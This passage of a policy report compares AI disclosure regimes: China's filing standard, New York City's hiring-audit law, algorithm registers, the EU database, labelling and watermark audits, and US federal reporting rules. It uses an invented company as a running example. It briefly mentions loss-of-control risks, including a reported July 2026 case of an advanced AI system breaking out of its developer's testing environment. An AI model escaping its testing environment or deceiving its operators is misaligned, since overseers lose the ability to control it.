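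The standard also covers more than political control. Even its first heading includes terrorism, violence and pornography, which many governments restrict. The test questions must include at least 450 on discrimination, compared with at least 400 on "socialist core values". The standard also addresses privacy, copyright and the protection of minors, and its rules on consent for training data resemble European data-protection rules.

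The filing can also be read as giving a regulator unusually full information before release. For Heron, the assessment would cover the sources of the training data, the annotation rules, the filtering results, the refusal rates and the security audits. A public system card would cover few of these in the same detail. Through this routine procedure, the CAC also learns which companies run public chatbots and which products depend on whose models, without first having to suspect anyone.

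This reading holds for content and training data but not for severe risks. None of the 31 risks covers biological, chemical or nuclear weapons, or an AI system escaping human control, deceiving its operators or copying itself. Instructions for making a bomb would probably count as a bad answer under a broader entry, such as promoting terrorism or illegal content. But Marlow could meet every minimum in the standard without asking Heron any questions about weapons.

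The 90 percent pass mark shows that the drafters had in mind harms that may be tolerable if they are rare, such as an offensive or inaccurate answer. The same limit would be useless for weapons, where one correct set of instructions could be enough. The tests also examine only a model's answers to questions, not what it can do with tools over many steps, such as breaking into a network. The security requirements do cover hostile inputs and backdoors, but mainly to protect the service from attackers rather than to protect other people from the service. According to the police bureau, most operators likewise concentrate on stopping their models from saying the wrong thing and have little verifiable control over outputs and data flows.

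Officials could ask about weapons or loss of control during their own assessments, since the 2021 provisions let them demand technical help and data. But the standard gives companies no reason to prepare evidence on these risks in advance. The CAC could therefore have complete files on all 1,245 services without knowing whether any of the underlying models would help someone make a pathogen.

Chinese institutions have begun to call for the missing tests. The World Internet Conference report of November 2026 recommends testing for dangerous capabilities before deployment wherever the consequences could be widespread and hard to reverse. It also recommends that developers set capability thresholds in advance and keep the means to shut a system down. The Chinese developers Alibaba Cloud, Baidu and MiniMax contributed to the report and helped draft the national standard. The report's recommendations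 are not binding, and the standard contains nothing equivalent.

The standard also has no compute threshold, so Heron, at 8.5 × 10^25 FLOP, would face the same question bank and pass marks as a much smaller chatbot. The filing requirements depend on whether the public can use the service. Marlow could train a far more capable model and keep it for its own research without having to make either filing with the CAC.

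## Public registers and posted audits whose compliance has been counted

Outsiders cannot count how many companies meet the Chinese standard, because the test results are not public. Several narrower rules, most of them older than the laws on frontier models, require organisations to publish what they report about hiring software and the algorithms that public bodies use. Researchers, auditors and journalists could therefore look for these documents, and they found few.

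### New York City's audits of hiring software

New York City Council's *Local Law 144* (2021) was the first law to require bias audits of commercial algorithms. It applies to employers and employment agencies that use an "automated employment decision tool" to screen applicants or pick staff for promotion. They must hire an independent auditor to test the tool every year, post a summary of the results on their website and tell candidates that they use the tool. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) began enforcing the law on 5 July 2023. Fines range from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day.

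The audit compares how often the tool favours people of different sexes and races. Suppose Marlow, the invented AI company, uses software to choose whom to interview for a job in New York. If 100 men and 100 women apply and the software selects 50 of the men and 40 of the women, the selection rates are 0.5 and 0.4. The women's "impact ratio" is their rate divided by that of the group with the highest rate, or 0.4 / 0.5 = 0.8. US regulators use a rule of thumb, the four-fifths rule, under which a ratio below 0.8 suggests possible discrimination. Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so Marlow could publish a ratio of 0.3 and still comply, although other laws against discrimination would apply.

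For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright and colleagues recruited 155 students at Cornell University to look for these audits and notices as a job seeker would. The researchers listed recent employers of Cornell graduates, leading internship providers and employers they already knew had posted audits, then drew 391 from the list at random. Between 24 October and 9 November 2023, the students spent up to 30 minutes on each employer, searching its website and its pages on LinkedIn and Indeed. The researchers then checked every document the students recorded and emailed the employers to ask about anything the search had missed.

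| Employers | Number searched | Posted an audit | Posted a notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| With jobs open in New York City | 267 | 14 | 12 |
| Without jobs open there | 124 | 4 | 1 |
| All | 391 | 18 | 13 |

Only 11 employers had posted both documents. Employers put these documents in page footers, FAQs and drop-down menus, often among privacy notices and diversity statements. Only 31 percent of the documents that students flagged as possible audits were audits.

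The sample leans towards professional jobs, and the students did not submit applications, so they could not see notices that employers sent only to applicants. However, including employers already known to have posted audits would tend to raise the count.

A later, much longer search also found little. Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, spent hundreds of hours looking for every audit that employers, software vendors and auditors had posted since the law took effect. By November 2024 they had 44 reports from 31 organisations, some of them software vendors, and had found audits for only about 2 percent of Fortune 500 companies. The law requires a new audit every year, but only 13 of the 25 reports from 2023 were followed by another in 2024. Some employers posted the new audit at the old one's web address, which erased the earlier results. The city kept no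 public collection, so the researchers had to save copies themselves.

### Why a missing notice does not prove a breach

Wright and colleagues warn against reading these counts as evidence of mass disobedience. The law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other factors, including human judgment. The law applies if Marlow's managers weigh the software's score more heavily than the interview, but not if they weigh the two equally. Marlow decides which description fits, and nobody outside the company can tell whether it is right.

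An employer with nothing on its website might not use such a tool, or might have correctly decided that the law doesn't cover its tool. It might also be in breach because it doesn't know about the law, is still looking for an auditor or won't publish its audit. Or the document may exist where the students couldn't find it, such as in an email to applicants. Wright and colleagues use the term "null compliance" for cases where the public cannot tell whether a missing document is a breach.

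The study's figures put the compliance rate anywhere from about 5 percent, if the law covered all 267 employers with jobs open in New York, to 100 percent, if it covered only the 14 that posted an audit. The study can't narrow that range because nobody knows how many of the 267 used a covered tool.

Employers' replies to the emails gave some idea of how they used this discretion. Of the 26 that replied, 23 said the law did not apply to them and two others supplied audits. One company said it used automated tools elsewhere but had chosen not to use them for jobs in New York. In that case the law had changed an employer's conduct without producing a document, so a count of posted audits would miss the effect.

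### Why an employer might keep an audit to itself

Self-classification causes more trouble because publishing can hurt employers. An employer that posts a low impact ratio gives evidence to anyone who wants to sue it for discrimination. Wright and colleagues put the theoretical maximum fine for ignoring Local Law 144 at $547,500 a year, or $1,500 a day, and note that a discrimination case can cost far more. A company's lawyers might therefore advise against publishing.

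The posted audits fit this explanation. Of the 386 impact ratios that Wright and colleagues collected, only nine were below 0.8. Yet auditors interviewed for a companion study reported that many, if not most, of the tools on the market fail the four-fifths rule. Several auditors also had clients who paid for an audit of a covered tool and then declined to post it. One employer took down a report with ratios below 0.8 for two groups and did not reply when the researchers asked about it, though it may have stopped using the tool in New York.

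Employers do publish some bad results, however. Gerchick and colleagues found that 53 percent of the 116 audits in their 44 reports included at least one ratio below 0.8. The two findings are compatible because a single audit can contain many ratios and needs only one below 0.8 to count toward the 53 percent. Selective publication remains plausible, but nobody has measured how common it is.

A posted audit may also be less informative than it appears. In 83 percent of the audits, the auditor left some applicants out of the calculation because they had not given their race or sex. Suppose 20 of Marlow's applicants did not state their sex, in addition to the 200 who did. If all 20 were women and the software rejected them all, the women's selection rate would be 40 out of 120 and their impact ratio would fall to about 0.67. If it selected all 20, the rate would be 60 out of 120 and the ratio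 would be 1.

Gerchick and colleagues made this calculation for the published audits and found that 70 percent of the ratios could be below 0.8 in the worst case, which they acknowledge is unlikely. The share fell to 28 percent when they assumed that the missing applicants were distributed like the known ones.

Some auditors used invented data, which the law allows when there are too few real applications. In at least one case, the auditor generated the applicants' scores with a random-number function. An employer could meet the posting duty with such an audit, but it would not show how the employer's tool treats real applicants.

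### Complaints and staff

The New York State Comptroller audited how the city enforced the law from July 2023 to June 2025 and published the findings in December 2025. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the auditors judged enforcement "ineffective".

The department relied mainly on complaints from the public. The auditors tested this by calling the city's 311 helpline with questions about hiring tools, and 75 percent of their calls never reached the department. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the helpline told one caller to take the complaint to the employer. Few people complained, and the department had not looked into why.

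Even a working helpline would have a limited effect. An applicant can complain only if she knows that software scored her, and employers may not have posted the notice that would tell her. She would also need to know how much weight the employer gave to the score.

The department reviewed 32 companies that had posted audits and found one instance of non-compliance. The Comptroller's staff examined the same companies and found at least 17 potential instances, involving the quality of the audits, the independence of the auditors, the data they used and how employers posted the results. These do not show that 17 of the 32 companies broke the law, because the violations are only potential and several could belong to one company. The Comptroller's staff attributed the difference partly to the department's failure to use its own enforcement workbook or consult the city's technology office.

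The department had taken the 32 names from lists that Cornell researchers and the American Civil Liberties Union had published. Those lists covered only employers that had already come forward, so employers that had posted nothing were left out of the check.

The department replied that there was no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that its resources were limited. It accepted 10 of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part, but declined to study why complaints were so rare or to set up a process for finding breaches without them. The lack of evidence is a weak argument, because a system that waits for complaints and misroutes most of them would produce little evidence of non-compliance even if it were widespread.

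It is less clear whether the law or the budget held the department back. Wright and colleagues wrote that the law gives it no power to investigate on its own initiative. Timko and Schmidt report that the Comptroller's staff concluded it may act without a complaint but rarely does. Timko and Schmidt write for DCI Consulting, which sells these audits and would gain from stricter enforcement. But the department's own reply supports them, since it attributed its reliance on complaints to a lack of resources.

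The department's resources have since grown. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This In New York City* (2026) reports that the mayor plans to add 71 posts to its staff of 450. In September 2026 the department announced a division of 36 data scientists, technologists and economists to help build cases. On 1 October it and two other city agencies warned that relying on an algorithm does not excuse a breach of the law, according to The Legal 500's *New York City Broadens Its Consumer Protection And Antitrust Enforcement Agenda* (2026). The department now has more of the skills that the Comptroller found it wasn't using, but it also has to enforce the city's other consumer and worker laws.

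### The British and Dutch government registers

Registers of government algorithms have filled slowly, even though governments can order their own departments to publish and public bodies have less reason than private employers to fear a lawsuit over a published document.

The United Kingdom first published its Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard in November 2021. Public bodies fill in this common form to explain how and why they use an algorithmic tool, and the government puts the completed records online. In February 2024 the government announced that the standard, until then optional, would become mandatory for central departments. Data in government's *Making the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) mandatory across government* (2025) describes a phased introduction from March 2024. Each organisation lists its own tools and decides which are in scope. A tool is in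 scope if it significantly influences decisions affecting the public or deals with the public directly.

At first the requirement made little difference. Burges Salmon's *How is AI being used in UK government* counts only two new records in 2024 before the Guardian reported on the gap that November. Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, admitted to the newspaper that the public sector had not taken transparency seriously enough. His department said more records were coming. The government's *Working in the open* puts the total at more than 70 by May 2025. A private copy of the collection, Tesseract Academy's *Algorithmic transparency corpus*, held 136 records from 73 public bodies in August 2026.

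The increase after November 2024 suggests that departments could produce records once ministers and the press were paying attention. Formal sanctions were weak. Under *Publish a record of algorithmic tools using the ATRS* (2025), a department seeking approval for certain high-risk spending must explain how it is meeting the requirement, but it is not automatically refused if it admits that it isn't. The duty also excludes police forces, which are some of the most sensitive users. The technology department (DSIT) confirmed this in *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard*, a reply to an information request, and said it had received only two records from them.

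None of the British totals shows what share of the tools in use the register covers. The Netherlands is better documented because its auditors made their own inventory. Ministerie van BZK's *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties* (2025), a letter from the Dutch interior ministry to parliament, dates the launch of the Algorithm Register to early 2022. In 2024 the Netherlands Court of Audit (Algemene Rekenkamer) surveyed AI use at 70 government bodies for its report *Focus op AI bij de rijksoverheid*. Members of the Eerste Kamer, the Dutch senate, cited the report as finding that only 5 percent of high-risk systems were in the register.

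Public bodies had no legal duty to register their systems, and they classified the systems themselves. In November 2024 members of the Tweede Kamer, the lower house, asked the government how it would guarantee that every high-risk system was registered in time. The responsible state secretary answered that he was encouraging public bodies to publish and contacting them about it. In another answer to the Tweede Kamer, the government said that listing, assessing and registering systems takes time and staff, and that every ministry had promised to register at least its high-risk systems by the end of 2025. The register had about 1,000 entries by September 2025, when the interior ministry reported to parliament on whether to make registration a legal duty.

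A low number of entries can also reflect full compliance. The Ministry of General Affairs, the prime minister's department, has one entry. It told the Tweede Kamer that it had listed all its algorithms in 2024, assessed the impact of each and found only one that needed registering. Readers can take that number seriously because the ministry described the inventory behind it, which New York's employers don't have to do.

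New York City also relies on its agencies to report which AI tools they use, according to a state audit covered by City & State (2026).

### The EU database of high-risk systems

The EU's AI Act will require companies to register AI systems used in sensitive areas, which it calls high-risk. These include recruitment, so software like Marlow's would be covered in Europe as well as in New York. Under the Act, the provider, meaning the company that puts the system on the market, must register it before doing so.

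The Act as passed in 2024 requires the provider to enter:

- its name and contact details, and the system's trade name
- the system's purpose, with a basic description of its data and how it works
- whether the system is on sale, in use or withdrawn, and in which EU countries
- the declaration that the system meets the Act's requirements
- the instructions for use, which must include its level of accuracy.

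Anyone can look up most entries. Systems for law enforcement, migration, asylum and border control go into a closed section, which only the Commission and certain national authorities can read. Detailed technical documentation stays with the provider unless an authority asks for it. Convergence Analysis expected the database to work mostly as a contact directory. For most systems this list supports that view, although officials could test the accuracy figures.

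A provider can also judge that a system meant for one of the sensitive areas is not high-risk. The Act allows this if the system poses no significant risk, for example because it performs a narrow procedural task or only prepares material for a human assessment. A tool that converts CVs into a common format might qualify. The exemption excludes systems that profile individuals, so Marlow's scoring software would not qualify.

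The 2024 Act requires a provider that uses this exemption to register anyway, with a short summary of its reasons. An authority can then see who has claimed to be exempt and choose which claims to check. New York's department has no such list. A provider could still avoid registering by deciding that its product isn't intended for a sensitive area.

In November 2025 the Commission proposed to drop this registration as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the Act, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission announced Proposal for Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation*. *AI Omnibus*, by the digital rights network EDRi, describes a joint letter in which 60 organisations, public authorities and individuals urged lawmakers to reject the change because a company could avoid the database just by claiming that its system was not high-risk.

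Lawmakers appear to have kept the registration duty. According to Digital Policy Alert's *European Parliament and Council of the EU reached provisional agreement*, the deal of 7 May 2026 requires providers to register their systems in the EU database. The Council adopted the amendments on 29 June.

The Omnibus did postpone the high-risk rules themselves. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) confirms that the amendments are in force and move the deadlines to 2027 and 2028. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The earlier date applies to systems used in the listed sensitive areas, including recruitment, and the later one to AI built into products already covered by EU safety law, such as machinery and medical devices.

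## Labels on AI-generated content and notices to users

Some disclosure rules require companies to label the pictures, recordings or text that their AI systems generate, or to tell people that they are talking to a machine. This information goes to viewers and users, and seldom to officials. Hiring audits and government registers, by contrast, describe the software itself.

A visible label is a caption, logo or spoken phrase that people can notice, while a machine-readable mark is hidden in the file for software to find. Convergence Analysis reviewed both in 2024, before the rules compared here began to apply.

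### How hidden marks work and get lost

Ordinary editing can destroy a watermark hidden in the last binary digits of an image file. *Adoption of Watermarking Measures for AI-Generated content* (Rijsbosch, van Dijck and Kollnig, 2025) describes two more elaborate methods. The first converts the picture into the mathematical form that image compression uses and hides the watermark there, which makes it harder to destroy. The second works with diffusion models, which turn random noise into a picture step by step. The developer puts a known pattern into the starting noise, and a detector later looks for traces of it.

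A watermark is useful only to someone who has a detector for it. Google has released a detector for its images, while Meta says it uses an invisible watermark but has not shared a way to detect it. A public detector lets anyone check a picture, but people trying to erase the mark can also use it to test whether they have succeeded.

Metadata is text stored in an image file alongside the picture, and it can name the tool that made the image. Since anyone can edit this text, the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group, has published a standard for signing it. The company that makes the image adds a cryptographic signature, and software can then detect changes to the signed information.

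The signature protects against forgery but not deletion. Social media platforms often strip metadata from uploads to save bandwidth and protect privacy, which removes the signature too. One remedy is a fingerprint, a code calculated from the picture itself. If the company has stored the code in a database, software can match a stripped copy to its original record.

Suppose Marlow, the invented company, adds an image generator to its model Heron, and a user makes a convincing picture of a flooded town. The file has a watermark and signed metadata. The user posts it on a platform that strips the metadata and has no detector for Marlow's watermark, so viewers see an unlabeled picture that looks like an ordinary photograph. They can't take the lack of a label as evidence that the picture is genuine.

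### The rules in China, the EU and California

China's rules took effect on 1 September 2025. The Cyberspace Administration of China's *Measures for Identifying Synthetic Content Generated by Artificial Intelligence* (2025) require companies that offer generative services to add hidden labels to file metadata. They also require visible labels, including in files that users download or export. Loeb & Loeb's *China's AI Labeling Measures and Mandatory National Standards Take Effect September 1* (2025) lists text, images, audio, video and virtual scenes as the types of content covered.

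App stores must ask whether an app offers generative AI and check its labelling materials. Users who post synthetic content must declare it and use the platform's labelling function. The measures also forbid anyone to maliciously delete, forge or hide a label, or to supply tools for doing so, according to Rahmat Lim & Partners' *China further regulates AI-generated content*. A mandatory national standard sets the format of the labels. The internet, telecoms, police and broadcasting authorities penalise violations under existing laws.

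Companies such as DeepSeek, Zhipu AI and Douyin introduced watermarks, disclaimers or detection tools, according to the summary in Caixin Global's *China Enforces AI Content Labeling Rules to Curb Misuse* (2025). Caixin labels that summary as AI-generated and "for reference only".

Article 50 of the EU AI Act has applied since 2 August 2026. Providers must mark synthetic audio, images, video and text in a machine-readable way that is as robust as is technically feasible. Deployers, the organisations that use AI systems, must disclose deep fakes, which the Act defines as AI-made or altered images, audio or video that resemble real people, places or events and would falsely appear authentic.

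Deployers must also disclose AI-generated text that they publish to inform the public on matters of public interest. Compliance Hub explains that they are exempt if a person has reviewed the text and someone holds editorial responsibility for it. For plainly artistic, satirical or fictional works, they need only disclose deep fakes in a way that does not spoil the audience's enjoyment. Open-source systems are not exempt. Fines can reach 15 million euros or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover.

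The Digital Omnibus, which postponed the high-risk rules, also gave some providers more time to start marking AI-generated content. According to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, systems on the market before 2 August had until 2 December 2026, while newer ones had to comply at once. The Commission has published guidelines, and a voluntary code of practice covers marking (Cobalt, *Digital Omnibus on AI*).

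California's AI Transparency Act also took effect on 2 August, but the state rewrote much of it within two months. According to Morgan Lewis' *New California AI Disclosure Rules Become Operative* (2026), the original version covered generators of images, video and audio with more than one million monthly visitors or users. Providers had to embed a hidden mark, let users add a visible label and offer a free detection tool.

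On 30 September California enacted SB 1000, which Morrison Foerster's *California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements* (2026) describes. The act removed the user threshold, so a new image generator from Marlow would now be covered even with a few thousand users. It also dropped the duty to offer a visible label. Providers must still embed a hidden mark where technically feasible, identifying the provider, the system and its version, and the time of creation. Cropping, resizing and colour changes do not trigger this duty. The act exempts services that offer only video games without user-generated content and, until 2029, assistive technology.

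The version of the California Legislature's *California AI Transparency Act* that took effect in August set a penalty of $5,000 per violation, which state or local lawyers could pursue in court. Each day of non-compliance counted separately, so a violation that lasted a year would have led to about $1.8 million in penalties. SB 1000 added a $50,000 penalty for falsely claiming the assistive-technology exemption. In the EU, a penalty of 3 percent of turnover would be 60 million euros for a company with an annual turnover of 2 billion euros.

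The rules for chatbot notices are simpler. Under Article 50, people must be told that they are dealing with an AI system unless this is obvious (FEDIL's *AI Act update*). The extra time for marking did not apply to this duty. From January 2027, California will bar businesses with annual revenue above $500 million from presenting customer-service chatbots as human (National Law Review's *California Enacts AI Spokespeople, Chatbots and Content Disclosures Laws*, 2026). These businesses must also disclose the chatbot if a reasonable person could take it for a human, and connect customers to a person on request. Another California law requires companion chatbots to remind children periodically that they are talking to an AI (National Law Review's *California Enacts Companion Chatbot Child Safety Requirements*).

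### Searching generated images for marks

More than a year before Article 50 applied, Rijsbosch and colleagues examined 50 widely used image generators. Most came from the top results in Google Search and Apple's App Store, and the rest from popular models and apps on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. The researchers made at least two pictures with each system, using one prompt for a PhD student and another for a deep fake of Donald Trump in a McDonald's. If a system refused the second prompt, they asked for a fake photograph of a flood in Maastricht. They then read each service's documentation and any available code, and ran detection software on the pictures.

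| Type of service | Systems tested | Hidden mark | Visible label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company using its own model | 10 | 8 | 2 |
| Service connected to another company's model | 15 | 6 | 3 |
| Model or app on Hugging Face | 10 | 2 | 0 |
| Service using an undisclosed model under its own brand | 15 | 3 | 4 |
| All | 50 | 19 | 9 |

Both totals overstate how many systems mark their pictures reliably. Of the 19 systems with hidden marks, five marked only some of their pictures, and six used only unsigned metadata, which is easy to remove. Five of the nine systems with visible labels let users turn them off, in some cases by paying.

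The study may also have missed some marks, because companies could use undisclosed watermarks. Some services had no download button, and saving the picture another way could have removed its metadata. The figures indicate how much work the industry still had to do on marking, but they are not a count of companies that broke the law.

Large companies with their own models usually added hidden marks, but the marks often did not appear in services that other companies built on the same models. Article 50 covers the finished system, not the model underneath, so an app maker that uses someone else's model must make sure that the app's pictures carry a mark, although the model's developer could build in a sturdier one. A few developers, such as Stability AI and Black Forest Labs, supplied most of the models that these services named. Rijsbosch and colleagues suggest treating companies that sell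 ready-to-use access to a model as system providers, which would bring them under the marking duty.

### Testing platforms and detectors

A mark in the file helps viewers only if the platform reads it and displays a label. In 2025 the news site Indicator published 516 posts containing AI-generated images and videos on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube. All five had promised to label such content, but only 169 posts, or 33 percent, received a correct label. Pinterest had the highest rate, at 55 percent. Google and Meta regularly failed to label material from their own generators.

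The test was repeated in March 2026 with more than 200 images and videos made with Google, Meta and OpenAI tools. Indicator's *AI labeling is still very much a work in progress* reports that LinkedIn and Pinterest labelled 67 percent, YouTube about half, TikTok about a third and Instagram 15 of 105. All the platforms except Instagram had improved since the first test.

Platforms were not always at fault for missing labels. Meta did not seem to be adding C2PA metadata to its AI images, and some of those images were labelled on Instagram but not on LinkedIn, TikTok or YouTube, according to *AI disclosure on social media* by IPTC, a standards body for the news industry. IPTC also notes that LinkedIn, Pinterest and YouTube correctly labelled everything made with OpenAI's models. Labelling can therefore work when the generator adds a mark that the platform reads.

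These audits tested voluntary promises, but from January 2027 California's act will require large online platforms to check the content they distribute for provenance data (information about its origin and editing history).

In August 2026 Indicator and the human rights organisation WITNESS tested the detectors that the new laws had made compulsory. They chose thirteen companies whose traffic exceeded California's original threshold, including Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Indicator's *AI generators are now required to offer detection tools* found that seven had no dedicated public detector. Only one of the other six had a detector that recognised every image from its own generator.

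Indicator published these results ten days after the laws took effect, and some companies may have complied since. SB 1000 has clarified that a company may rely on a qualifying third-party tool, so lacking its own detector no longer puts it in breach. But a detector that misses images generated by its own company's AI is a problem under either version of the act.

### The argument over partial labelling

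Supporters of labels see them as a cheap first step. The evidence supports them on cost, at least for hidden marks, which eight of the ten companies with their own models were adding before any EU duty applied. Rijsbosch and colleagues suggest that these companies had their own reasons, such as keeping AI-generated pictures out of their training data. They think visible labels were rare because companies feared annoying users, not because the labels were expensive or technically difficult.

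Critics worry that viewers who get used to labels will take unlabelled pictures for real ones. Suppose a feed contains 1,000 pictures, 100 of them AI-generated, and the platform never labels a genuine picture by mistake. At LinkedIn's labelling rate of 67 percent, 33 of the 933 unlabelled pictures would be AI-generated, or 3.5 percent. At Instagram's rate of about 14 percent, 86 of 986 would be, or 8.7 percent. That is not far below the 10 percent in the whole feed, so an Instagram user could infer very little from a missing label.

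The real figures are probably worse for deceptive pictures. Indicator used generators from large companies, some of which add marks, but someone who wants to deceive can choose a tool that adds none. Open models that run on a home computer make this easier.

The audits counted labels but did not measure what viewers believed, so they cannot show whether partial labelling misleads people. Indicator reports that people struggle to interpret labels and sometimes dismiss genuine pictures as synthetic. The counts do support treating a label as a useful sign that a picture is AI-generated, but drawing no conclusion when a label is missing. They also suggest that regulators would gain more from repeated tests of platforms and detectors than from companies' promises.

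### What regulators learn about severe risks

Regulators learn almost nothing about severe risks from labelling rules. An official who collected every mark on Heron's pictures would know which version made each one and when, but not whether Heron can write malicious code or help someone make a pathogen. Even the training-data summaries that the EU requires from developers of general-purpose models contain more information about the model itself.

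California's act requires a report to an authority in one case. If Marlow knows that a licensee of Heron has altered it so that it no longer meets the marking rules, Marlow must end the licence or notify the licensee within 72 hours. A notified licensee must fix or stop using the system and report back within 96 hours. If it doesn't, Marlow must inform the state's attorney general. The attorney general would learn that pictures were missing their marks, but nothing about the model's dangerous capabilities.

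## The US federal reporting rule of 2023 to 2025

For just under fifteen months, the US government had a reporting rule covering what labels leave out, including how companies train their most powerful models and what dangers they find in testing. President Biden created it on 30 October 2023 in Executive Order 14110, an instruction to federal agencies that did not need a vote in Congress. Section 4.2 gave the Secretary of Commerce 90 days to start requiring reports.

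### What companies had to report

The order applied to companies that were developing, or showed an intent to develop, "dual-use foundation models". It defines these as general models that perform well, or could easily be modified to perform well, at tasks that seriously threaten security, the economy or public health (Federal Register, 2023). Its examples are helping non-experts make weapons of mass destruction, automating cyberattacks and escaping human control through deception. A model counted even if it had safeguards against such uses.

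Until Commerce set its own technical conditions, the order relied on compute. It covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations, or 10^23 if the training data were mainly biological sequences such as DNA. Companies had to report:

- their current and planned training, and how they protected it from attack
- who owned and held the model's weights (the learned numbers that anyone with a copy can use to run the model), and how the company guarded them
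- the results of red-team tests, and what the company had done in response.

The order did not require companies to run any tests. Until the government published guidance on red-teaming, companies had to report the results of tests they had already done on biological weapons, software vulnerabilities, influence over real or virtual events, and self-replication, so a company that had never tested for these dangers had no results to report.

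Owners of large computing clusters also had to report each cluster's existence, location and total computing power. The threshold was a theoretical maximum of 10^20 operations per second in one data centre, or about 101,000 of the H100 chips in the earlier example. At full speed, such a cluster would perform 10^26 operations in less than twelve days. Marlow's 20,000 chips reach a fifth of that speed, and Heron used 8.5 × 10^25 operations, so Marlow would have had nothing to report unless it planned something bigger.

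### The Defense Production Act

The order based these duties on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that helps the president ensure that American industry can supply the country's defence. The act lets the government demand information from companies, inspect their records and premises, and take sworn testimony. It also covers studies of what industry can contribute to defence, and the Commerce Department had already used it to survey other sectors.

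Commerce explained in a proposed rule in the Federal Register (2024) that makers of military aircraft, signals equipment and cybersecurity software already used AI. The government therefore needed to know how many companies were building the most powerful models and whether those models were reliable and secure enough for defence work. Commerce wanted the red-team results partly because enemies might use the same models to develop weapons, and the government might have to invest in countermeasures.

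The Mercatus Center, a free-market research centre at George Mason University, noted that Biden based the order on a Cold War national defence law, although it thought wider worries about discrimination and job losses had motivated him. The objection to this use of the act is that Congress wrote it to secure supplies, not to supervise the safety of commercial software.

This objection is strongest against the red-team reports, because whether a chatbot would help a terrorist has little to do with what the defence industry can produce. But the act counts homeland security as part of national defence, and the power it gives to gather information is broad. A rule that let officials block a model's release would have been much harder to justify under the act, and Commerce did not propose one.

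### The proposed quarterly reports

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security published the proposed rule on 11 September 2024 and took comments for a month. It would have replaced a one-off survey with regular reports.

If the rule had been in force in 2025, companies would have had to send notices by 15 January, 15 April, 15 July and 15 October, each covering their plans for the next six months. If Marlow had planned to start training a successor to Heron that September, using 3 × 10^26 operations, it would therefore have emailed the Bureau by 15 April. If the Bureau had replied with questions on 1 May, Marlow would have had 30 days to answer. It would have had 14 days to complete any incomplete answer and seven days to respond to follow-up questions, with the option of asking for longer. Officials could have had the notice and all the answers by early summer, before training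 began.

The questions would have covered the three subjects in the order and any other information about safety, reliability or risks to national security. After filing a notice, a company with nothing further to report would have had to confirm this every quarter for seven quarters. The Bureau estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds and that answering would take them 5,000 hours a year in total. For 15 companies, that is about 330 hours each, or roughly eight weeks of one employee's time.

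The rule's most unusual feature was that the reporting duty began with training. Unlike China's filing rules, it would therefore have covered a powerful model that a company kept for its own research.

### What the government collected

The Bureau sent a mandatory survey on 26 January 2024, two days before the order's deadline, to companies it had identified as developing or planning such models. The September proposal refers to companies that had completed the survey, so the government received some answers. But the proposal doesn't give the number or contents of the replies, and the Defense Production Act forbids publishing them unless the president decides that secrecy would harm national defence. The published record therefore doesn't show whether officials learned anything new or acted on it.

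The Bureau may have received few test results, because it judged in September 2024 that the threshold was higher than "all or virtually all models in use". Reports on plans, security measures and clusters were probably more informative. The Bureau's estimate of zero to 15 companies is strangely wide for an agency that had surveyed the industry eight months earlier, though it may have been vague to protect the companies' answers.

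President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025, the day he took office (Congressional Research Service, *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*). This removed the instruction that the proposed rule was meant to carry out. If Congress had put the reporting duty in a statute, repealing it would have required another act of Congress.

### The registry that analysts proposed

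McKernon and colleagues published their registry design in the same month as the Commerce proposal. They also wanted to rely on information developers already had, but chose a later starting point and more ways for a model to qualify.

| | Federal duty, with the 2024 proposal | Registry proposed by McKernon and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| What triggers it | Training above 10^26 operations, or a cluster above 10^20 per second | 10^26 operations, 10^14 tokens of training data, 10^12 active parameters, or 10^23 operations in a high-risk field |
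| First report | Up to six months before training | Before public release |
| Updates | Every quarter | Twice a year |
| Hardware | Location and power of large clusters | Total computing capacity, without locations |
| Who can read it | Government only | Public list of registered models, with most details confidential |

Tokens are the small units, such as words or parts of words, into which developers divide training data. Active parameters are the parameters a model uses for a given input, and they can be a small fraction of the total.

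Some fields are more precise than the outline Marlow followed earlier. Developers would report compute and parameter count to within 10 percent, and the amount of training data to within 5 percent. They would name the types of layer in the model but not the exact configuration, and state which parts of the model outsiders can download. They would also list the safety indicators they monitor after release and the levels that trigger a response. The proposal's summary includes the origin of the training data, but the detailed recommendation leaves sources and copyright for later because companies would resist disclosing them.

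A developer could group similar models into a family and file a full entry only for a version that was clearly more powerful than the rest, for example by 20 percent. At that threshold, if the largest model in a family had taken 2 × 10^26 operations to train, a version trained with 2.2 × 10^26 would only need to be named on the register, while one trained with 2.5 × 10^26 would need a full entry.

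McKernon and colleagues considered registration during development but rejected it for now because early figures are less reliable and developers never release many of the models they train. They also thought Commerce's quarterly reports would burden companies without adding much information about safety. Their argument is reasonable for models that reach the public, but the registry would not list a model that a company used only in-house.

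The paper acknowledges that an unreleased model can do harm if someone steals it or the developer loses control of it during testing. In July 2026 Representative Erin Houchin said that one of the country's most advanced AI systems had broken out of its developer's testing environment that week, according to *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, published by Rep. Obernolte's office. A registry that starts at release would have had no entry for that system if the developer had not yet released it.

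Under the proposal, a national government agency would run the registry and outsource as little as possible. The proposal cites Boeing, which certified parts of its own aircraft for the US aviation regulator and later had a series of failures that investigators linked to that arrangement. It favors a national body because a city or state would struggle to enforce fines and a ban on using unregistered models.

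### Leaks, ageing thresholds and staff

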